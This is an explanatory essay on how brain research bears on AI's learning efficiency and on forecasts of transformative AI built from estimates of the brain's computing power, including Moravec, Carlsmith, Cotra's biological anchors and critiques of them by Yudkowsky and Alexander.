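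The same calculation limits how much knowledge of language a child could have inherited through evolution. The whole genome would fit into 750 megabytes, and it also has to encode the rest of the body. That is too little space for trillions of tokens' worth of facts, but easily enough for a good method of learning.

Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, thinks a child's language learning depends heavily on inborn rewards. In his view, the cortex and several other regions learn nearly everything from scratch, while the hypothalamus and brainstem are mostly inborn and steer that learning by supplying hunger, fear, pleasure and an interest in other people. A baby who enjoys voices and faces will get more useful practice at language than a system that treats all its data alike.

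Adam Marblestone, Greg Wayne and Konrad Kording argued in 2016 that the brain trains itself on many goals, which differ between regions and change as a child grows. For example, a crude inborn face detector could direct a baby's attention to faces until the cortex had learned to recognise them properly. The baby could then use that skill to learn where people are looking, and so what they are talking about. By contrast, a language model spends most of its training on one goal, predicting the next token.

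These accounts are plausible, but nobody has yet used them to build a model that learns language as well as a child from as few words. The BabyLM results give them little support, since the changes that helped most had no particular basis in biology. But the entrants hardly tested these accounts, because nobody knows the brain's inborn rewards in enough detail to copy them, and a model trained only on text can't see faces.

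### A hippocampus for language models

Others blame the way models remember. Park (2026), in *Position*, compares language models to implicit memory, which builds habits and skills through repetition and small corrections. The hippocampus can store an event after a single exposure. Park argues that AI will need an equivalent of the hippocampus before it can plan over long periods or keep track of what it does and doesn't know.

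Park sets out eight requirements for such a memory, mostly as equations. The system turns each experience into a code with thousands of entries, only a few of them active, so that it doesn't confuse similar experiences. It then strengthens the connections between entries that are active together. When part of the code appears later, those connections reactivate the rest, much as the word "summer" might bring back a whole day at the beach. The system has to do this after one experience, without relying on a prediction error to change the connections.

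Park also writes that solving high-level logical problems through statistical habit alone would be "nearly impossible". That is hard to reconcile with the theorems that models proved in 2026, unless the models already do more than form habits. Part of the argument also conflicts with evidence that a child can learn a language with a very poor memory for events. In 1997 Faraneh Vargha-Khadem and colleagues described three young people who had suffered damage to the hippocampus early in life, one of them at birth. They couldn't reliably remember what had happened that day, but they had learned to speak and read, had attended ordinary schools and knew a fairly normal range of facts. Some of their hippocampal tissue survived and may have helped them learn.

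Seol (2026), an independent researcher, argues almost the opposite in *The Giant Hippocampus*. Seol thinks that the transformer already resembles the hippocampus, because both link items together and predict sequences, and that AI lacks the brain's other specialised structures. Seol's best example is the convolutional network, which learned to recognise images from less data than later designs needed because its layout already suited images. That is a good reason to expect built-in structure to reduce the data a network needs. But if one paper can treat the transformer as a hippocampus and another can treat it as a system without one, the resemblance is too loose a basis for deciding what to add. Engineers would have to build the missing part and then remove it to find out whether it helps, as others did with the puzzle-solving network modelled on the brain.

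### The same learning on other hardware

None of these proposals requires neurons. Jiang and colleagues ran a form of replay on ordinary chips and got a large improvement. Park's memory is a set of equations, and a reward is a number that a program can compute. Byrnes expects people to run brain-like learning on computers one day. In Marr's terms, these proposals all belong to the algorithmic level. If they explain why children need so few words to learn a language, they are evidence for the importance of cognitive architecture and against the idea that living tissue is essential.

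Learning efficiently is also different from being able. A student who reads a textbook ten times may know it as well as one who reads it twice, and a model that needed trillions of tokens can still prove a theorem. However, some abilities consist of learning quickly. For example, a new employee has to learn a firm's habits from the few examples available there, and reading more text from elsewhere would not teach those habits.

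Language models are trained on huge amounts of text, but a trained model can learn to translate a new language from much less. In 2024 Google gave Gemini 1.5 a grammar book, a word list and about 400 translated sentences in Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers. The model then translated from English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same materials. This differs from how a child learns a first language, because the person already spoke other languages and Gemini had been trained on them. Gemini also did not retain what it had learned of Kalamang after the conversation ended.

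Hardware is a real obstacle to changing a model's weights for every user. Chips are efficient when many people share one set of weights. If a model learned separately from each person, as a brain learns from its own life, each person would end up with a different set. The chip would then have to load each set separately and would lose most of the saving from sharing, which makes it competitive with a brain. The brain doesn't have to load weights, because its synapses change in place. Engineers can reduce the loading by giving each user a small set of extra weights on top of the shared ones. Olin-Ammentorp recommends a more radical change, developing cheap, dense memory that sits next to the circuits that use it, as it does in the brain.

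## Forecasts of AI based on the computing power of the brain

Long before capable AI systems existed, people used the brain to predict when they would arrive. They estimated how many operations a brain performs each second, then worked out when a computer of that speed would become affordable. This method requires deciding which events in a brain count as operations and assuming that a machine will need about as many.

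### From the retina to the whole brain

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated the brain's computing power from that of the retina, the nerve tissue at the back of the eye. He chose the retina because scientists understood it well and robots had to do some of the same work. He estimated that it detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. A robot's vision program needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take 10⁶ × 10 × 100 = 10⁹ instructions a second. A human brain is about 100,000 times as large as a retina, so matching the whole brain would take about 10¹⁴ instructions a second.

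Moravec checked this figure against chess. Deep Blue, the computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, ran at the equivalent of 3 × 10¹² instructions a second, a thirtieth of the estimate. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But nobody had measured that fraction, so a very different estimate could have passed the same check.

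In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec describes an earlier calculation that also began with the retina but scaled it up by the number of neurons instead of by volume. The result was 10¹³, a tenth of the estimate based on volume.

Both figures leave out most of what neurons do. Dividing 10¹⁴ instructions a second among 100 billion neurons gives 1,000 per neuron. Moravec thought this was probably too few to simulate a real neuron, which can send up to 1,000 precisely timed pulses a second. He was estimating how much computation an efficient program would need to do the job of a group of a thousand neurons, so he assumed that most of the physical detail doesn't matter.

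Moravec expected computers of this power to cost about $1,000 in the 2020s. He thought nobody would use a supercomputer to imitate one person "when millions of inexpensive original-model humans are available". He also expected large computers to do the training once and pass the results to many smaller machines, which is roughly how companies build and sell language models now. His hardware forecast was fairly good, since a chip that did 10¹⁴ operations a second cost about $10,000 in 2020, but a program that could think had to be developed separately.

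### How much of a neuron to count

Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then working for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, consulted more than 30 experts, including Rosa Cao, for *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). The paper gives a range instead of a single number, measured in FLOP/s, or arithmetic operations (such as additions or multiplications) per second.

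His main method was to estimate the computing power needed to model the brain's signals well enough to do the tasks the brain does. A brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and each receives 0.1 to 1 signals per second. If a computer needs between 1 and 100 FLOPs to calculate each signal's effect, the total is between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

Physics suggests an upper limit on the brain's computing power. Erasing one bit of information at body temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so a brain running on 20 watts can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. If every FLOP erases at least one bit, the brain can't do the equivalent of more than about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. Carlsmith didn't consider this argument conclusive, but it agreed with his other evidence. He concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s was more likely than not to be enough to perform tasks as well as the brain, given the right software, and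 put the chance that a computer would need more than 10²¹ FLOP/s at less than 10%.

These are estimates of how much computing power would be enough, not of the minimum. A procedure unlike the brain's might need far less. Carlsmith also left open how hard it would be to create the software.

The case for a much higher figure comes from studies of single neurons. In 2021 David Beniaguev and colleagues trained an artificial network to imitate a detailed computer model of one neuron from a rat's cortex, predicting its output to the millisecond. *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree* reports that the network had seven layers and 9.2 million weights, though four layers did nearly as well. When Beniaguev's team removed one type of receptor from the model neuron, a network with a single hidden layer was enough, which means that much of the complexity came from that receptor.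 *Dendrites and Efficiency* mentions a 2003 study by Panayiota Poirazi and Bartlett Mel that needed only two layers. But studies of that kind predicted a neuron's average rate of firing, which is easier than predicting the time of each pulse.

Using 9.2 million weights once every millisecond, with one multiplication and one addition per weight, takes about 1.8 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s for each neuron. All 86 billion neurons in a human brain would take 1.6 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, over a million times Carlsmith's figure of 10¹⁵.

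This estimate is probably far higher than what thinking requires. Most of the brain's neurons are small cells in the cerebellum with few inputs, and a trained network is unlikely to be the most efficient way to imitate even a large neuron. Brains are also inefficient at imitating computers. Moravec estimated that a person can carry out less than one computer instruction a second, which would make a brain far slower than a pocket calculator.

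Simulations of the fruit fly brain suggest that very simple neurons can be enough for some purposes. Philip Shiu and colleagues (2024) simulated more than 125,000 of a fly's neurons, using a map of about 50 million connections between them. Incoming signals raised or lowered each simulated neuron's voltage, which then drained back towards its resting level. If the voltage reached a threshold, the neuron fired and reset. The researchers gave every neuron the same settings and ignored its shape. When they activated the neurons that detect sugar, the simulation activated the neurons that a fly uses to extend its mouthparts, and it correctly predicted which other neurons help to start feeding.

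Janne Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) built a similar model of the part of the fly's brain that detects motion. The wiring diagram showed which cells connect to which, but not how the cells behave, so the researchers set the unknown values by training the model to detect motion. The activity of its simulated cells then agreed with measurements from 26 earlier studies.

These results are compatible with Beniaguev's, because the researchers wanted to reproduce different things. The exact timing of a neuron's pulses depends on its chemistry and shape, while how a taste of sugar leads to a feeding movement seems to depend mostly on wiring. A fly's neurons may also be simpler than a rat's. No experiment has established how much of a neuron's detail is needed to prove a theorem or run a business, which is what a forecaster wants to know.

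### Six estimates of the cost of training

Moravec had estimated the computing power needed to *run* an intelligent program. Training one takes far more computation, because the program has to run on a huge number of examples. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Carlsmith's, tried to estimate how many FLOPs it would take to train a transformative AI (TAI) model with the methods of 2020. She defined transformative AI roughly as AI that makes the economy grow ten times as fast.

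Four of her six estimates, or anchors, start from the speed of the brain and use the formula

training FLOPs = *F* × *H* × 1,700 × *P*^0.8

*F* is the computation the model does while handling as much material as a person handles in one second. Cotra multiplied Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ by ten, because human designs tend to be less efficient than natural ones. *P* is the number of weights. For three of the four anchors, she assumed the same ratio of computation to weights as in existing networks, which gave about 3 × 10¹⁴. The last part of the formula, 1,700 × *P*^0.8, is the number of examples a network of that size needs, based on experience with smaller networks.

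*H* is the horizon, the number of seconds a model has to work before its developers can tell whether it has done well. It might be one second for predicting the next word and years for an ability whose benefits take that long to appear. Cotra thought a transformative model would have to learn new skills as efficiently as people do. Evolution had improved that ability over generations lasting months or years, so training might need equally long horizons. But she thought developers might find shortcuts, such as rewarding each step of a long task. The length of the horizon was her largest source of uncertainty.

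Cotra applied the formula to a smaller problem, training a model to learn an unfamiliar video game as fast as a person. If the model has 3 billion weights, uses 10¹¹ FLOPs per second of experience and needs an hour of play per example, it needs about 6.5 × 10¹⁰ examples. Training then takes 10¹¹ × 3,600 × 6.5 × 10¹⁰, or about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOPs. That would have cost around $200 million in 2020, which could explain why nobody had trained one.

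| Anchor | What it takes from biology | Median training FLOPs | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation in a brain from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain's speed, with feedback within about 17 minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | Brain's speed, with one weight for each byte of DNA | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain's speed, with feedback after hours or days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
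| Long horizon | Brain's speed, with feedback after about a year | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | Computation in all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

Cotra weighted each anchor by how likely she thought it was to be roughly right. The remaining 10% covers the possibility that even the evolution anchor was too low.

For the lifetime anchor, Cotra multiplied 10¹⁵ FLOP/s by a billion seconds, about 32 years, and got 10²⁴ FLOPs. She then increased this a thousandfold because networks needed far more experience than children. Companies could nearly have afforded even that much computation, and she thought they would already have built such a model if it were possible. She therefore ruled out the cheapest possibilities, which raised the median to 10²⁸ FLOPs.

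For the genome anchor, Cotra set the number of weights at 750 million, the number of bytes in human DNA. Evolution searched for a compact set of instructions that builds a large brain, and perhaps engineers could do the same. She doubted that they could do it soon, because this approach would need about a million times more computation per weight than ordinary networks use.

The evolution anchor multiplies the time since the first neurons (10¹⁶ seconds) by the number of animals alive at once (10²¹) and the computation in each (10⁴ FLOP/s). The last two figures are those of nematodes, tiny worms so numerous that Cotra treated them as the average ancestor. Her total doesn't include the computation needed to simulate the animals' environment, which Nuño Sempere thought important. To put an upper limit on the same quantity, Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological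 Anchors Report*, calculated how much computation the sunlight reaching the Earth could have powered at the efficiency of a human body or brain. Their limits were 2 × 10⁴⁰ and 6 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP, slightly below Cotra's 10⁴¹.

### Turning computation into a date

To forecast a date, Cotra estimated when someone could afford this much computation. The research group Epoch AI summarizes her main assumptions. The price of computation would halve every 2.5 years. Better methods would halve the amount needed every two to three years. Spending on the largest training run would double every two years from 2025 until it reached 1% of the output of the world's largest economy. These assumptions gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052.

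GPT-3, the best-known language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOPs to train. Reaching 10³⁵ FLOPs, slightly above the medium-horizon anchor, requires a 10¹²-fold increase. If effective computation (the amount available, adjusted for better methods) grows *g*-fold each year, that increase takes 12 / log₁₀ *g* years.

In February 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander compared Cotra's assumptions with what had happened since, in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* on Astral Codex Ten. He put the growth she had expected at 3.6-fold a year and the actual growth at 10.7-fold. Growth of twelve orders of magnitude takes about 22 years at the slower rate and about 12 at the faster one, which moves the date from 2042 to 2032, counting from 2020. Cotra's own median was later than 2042 partly because she expected growth to slow, and her assumptions imply only about 2.5-fold growth a year after 2025.

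The brain estimate matters much less, unless it is wildly wrong. On the lifetime and genome anchors, a tenfold error in the estimate changes the amount of computation needed tenfold, which shifts the date by 1.8 years at the slower rate and by one year at the faster. The same error has a larger effect on the three horizon anchors, because a model that does more computation also has more weights and so needs more training examples. Cotra put the combined effect at about a hundredfold, which shifts the date by 3.6 years at the slower rate and by two at the faster.

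But a forecaster who thinks a machine must imitate every neuron as closely as Beniaguev's network did has to raise the estimate of the brain's computing power a millionfold. At the slower rate, that adds about 11 years to forecasts based on the lifetime and genome anchors and about 22 years to those based on the horizon anchors. Whether neural details matter can therefore change the forecast by one or two decades, compared with a few years for the usual disagreements about the brain's speed.

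### The 20-watt objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the dangers of advanced AI, thought no correction to the numbers would make these forecasts work. His *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) presents the argument as an imaginary conversation with Moravec, Cotra's employer and others. A brain uses about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. Brains and chips use energy too differently for the comparison to be useful. Yudkowsky argued that they use computation just as differently, and that comparing FLOPs seems more sensible only because we know less about how a brain uses computation.

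One difference between brains and chips is speed. A typical neuron can fire at most about 200 times a second, so whatever a person does in half a second takes no more than about 100 steps in a row. The brain makes up for this by doing an enormous number of steps at once. A chip can do a billion steps in a row. It can imitate many slow processes by running them in turn, but a long chain of fast steps can't in general be split among slow processes. Yudkowsky was therefore confident that someone who knew how could build a human-level mind with fewer operations a second than a brain uses.

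The amount of computation needed also depends on how much people know about building minds, which nobody can graph. Because knowledge tends to accumulate, Yudkowsky expected estimates based on current methods to be too high. He recalled that around 2006 someone had used the computation in evolution to argue that AGI was far away. Later researchers trained networks with backpropagation, which takes far less computation than repeating evolution. Moravec had once thought 10¹³ operations a second would be enough for strong AI. Yudkowsky pointed out that supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, two years earlier than Moravec had forecast, without producing strong AI.

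The comparison with watts is slightly unfair, because more computation improves a network's performance in a way that developers can measure and predict, while more electricity helps only by powering more computation. Cotra's approach relied on this link between computation and performance, which has largely held. But we can't infer from it how much computation would match human ability, and Yudkowsky's objection applies fully to that estimate.

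Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run Open Philanthropy, defended a more modest use of the method in Cold Takes' *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard, but still found the method useful for setting limits, because if a brute-force approach would probably work by a certain date, a cleverer one could work sooner. This argument is compatible with Yudkowsky's view that such estimates are too high, and it means that the median of 2052 was a poor guide to when to expect transformative AI.

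### A wrong number or a wrong method

By 2026, forecasts centred on the 2050s seemed far too late. Cotra had already moved her median to 2040 in 2022. Astral Codex Ten attributes the error mainly to her assumption about how quickly better methods would reduce the computation needed. She expected methods to improve by about 30% a year, but they improved by about 200%. Correcting only this figure raises the growth in effective computation from 3.6-fold to about 8.3-fold a year, and shortens the time to cross twelve orders of magnitude from 22 years to 13.

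Cotra had relied mostly on a study of image recognition by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They found that by 2019 a network could match AlexNet, a network from 2012, with 44 times less training computation, which means the computation needed had halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers couldn't measure how close they were to it and might have to solve several separate problems. Improvement of 200% a year would halve the computation needed every seven or eight months. Alexander explains that matching AlexNet had become easy, and that progress looks much slower on easy tasks because researchers have already found most of the savings.

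Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on this part of her model than on any other. Marius Hobbhahn also noticed the problem, and in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* he used a shorter halving time of 1.3 to 1.6 years, which was still too long.

Alexander thinks the anchors themselves held up well. The highest and lowest roughly cancel out, and keeping only the medium-horizon anchor barely changes the result. He also credits Cotra with predicting that progress would come from building ever larger data centres.

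Other critics reply that this is too generous to the method. Multiplying several rough guesses often works because some errors are too high and others too low. If five independent guesses are each off by about a factor of two, the answer is typically off by a factor of 2^√5, which is less than five. But this requires every guess to be roughly right. If nobody knows how the computation in a brain relates to the computation needed for AI, that step could be wrong by any amount. Averaging several anchors doesn't help if they all depend on a relationship that may not exist. On this view, the number of worms in the sea is irrelevant to how engineers will build AI, and if a procedure gives such a number a weight of 10%, we should doubt its other numbers too.

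These critics also point out that developers improved models in a way Cotra had not included, by letting them do more computation when they answer. Alexander thinks this change is too small, on a scale of twelve orders of magnitude, to explain the error, but the critics see it as the kind of surprise that Yudkowsky expected.

Alexander better explains why the date was wrong, since correcting one number removes most of the error. But the critics are right that this doesn't confirm the anchors. No AI system has made the economy grow ten times as fast, so nobody knows how much computation that takes. A forecast with the wrong anchor can still come close to the right date if another error offsets it.

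The theorems that models proved in 2026 hint that a transformative model may take less computation to train than Cotra expected. Suppose a leading model took 10²⁷ FLOPs to train, and methods had become three times as efficient each year since 2020. With the methods of 2020, the same training would have taken 3⁶, or 729, times as much computation, about 7 × 10²⁹ FLOPs. That lies between the lifetime and short-horizon anchors, and Cotra had put 85% of her weight on anchors higher than this. Proving theorems is only part of what a transformative model would have to do, but many people expected it to be among the hardest parts.

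### Yardstick, proof and blueprint

The brain's computing power is useful only for very rough estimates of how much computation AI needs. Moravec's figure and the middle of Carlsmith's range differ by a factor of ten, which is good agreement for such a difficult quantity. However, both assumed that the details inside a neuron mostly don't matter, so their agreement isn't evidence for that assumption. Their figures also don't measure how much computation a procedure different from the brain's needs, which has depended heavily on what engineers knew. At a threefold improvement each year, the computation needed for the same result falls by a factor of about 700 in six years.

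This fits the middle claim fairly well. Computation is a resource, and the amount available made a large difference to what AI systems could do. The forecast went wrong mainly because better training methods and network designs made each operation more useful, and these are improvements to the procedure, not to the material that carries it out. But nobody in this dispute compared systems built with different amounts of neural detail, so it provides only indirect evidence about neurons.

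The brain is much stronger as proof of what is possible. If Carlsmith's estimate is right, a brain can reach adult ability with about 10²⁴ FLOPs of experience, starting from what evolution has built in. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model took nearly 40 times as much computation to train. So there must be more efficient ways to learn than the one Meta used, though engineers would still have to find them. If Cao's objection is right, the proof covers only living brains, because no count of FLOPs captures everything a brain does.

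None of these forecasts treated the brain as a design to copy. Cotra used its speed, its lifetime and the size of its genome, but not how it arranges memory or control. The fly simulations do copy a brain's wiring, which required a complete map of it. A human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons as a fly's, and nobody has mapped the wiring of a whole one. Even with such a map, researchers would have to use training, as Lappalainen's team did, to work out settings that can't be read from the wiring.
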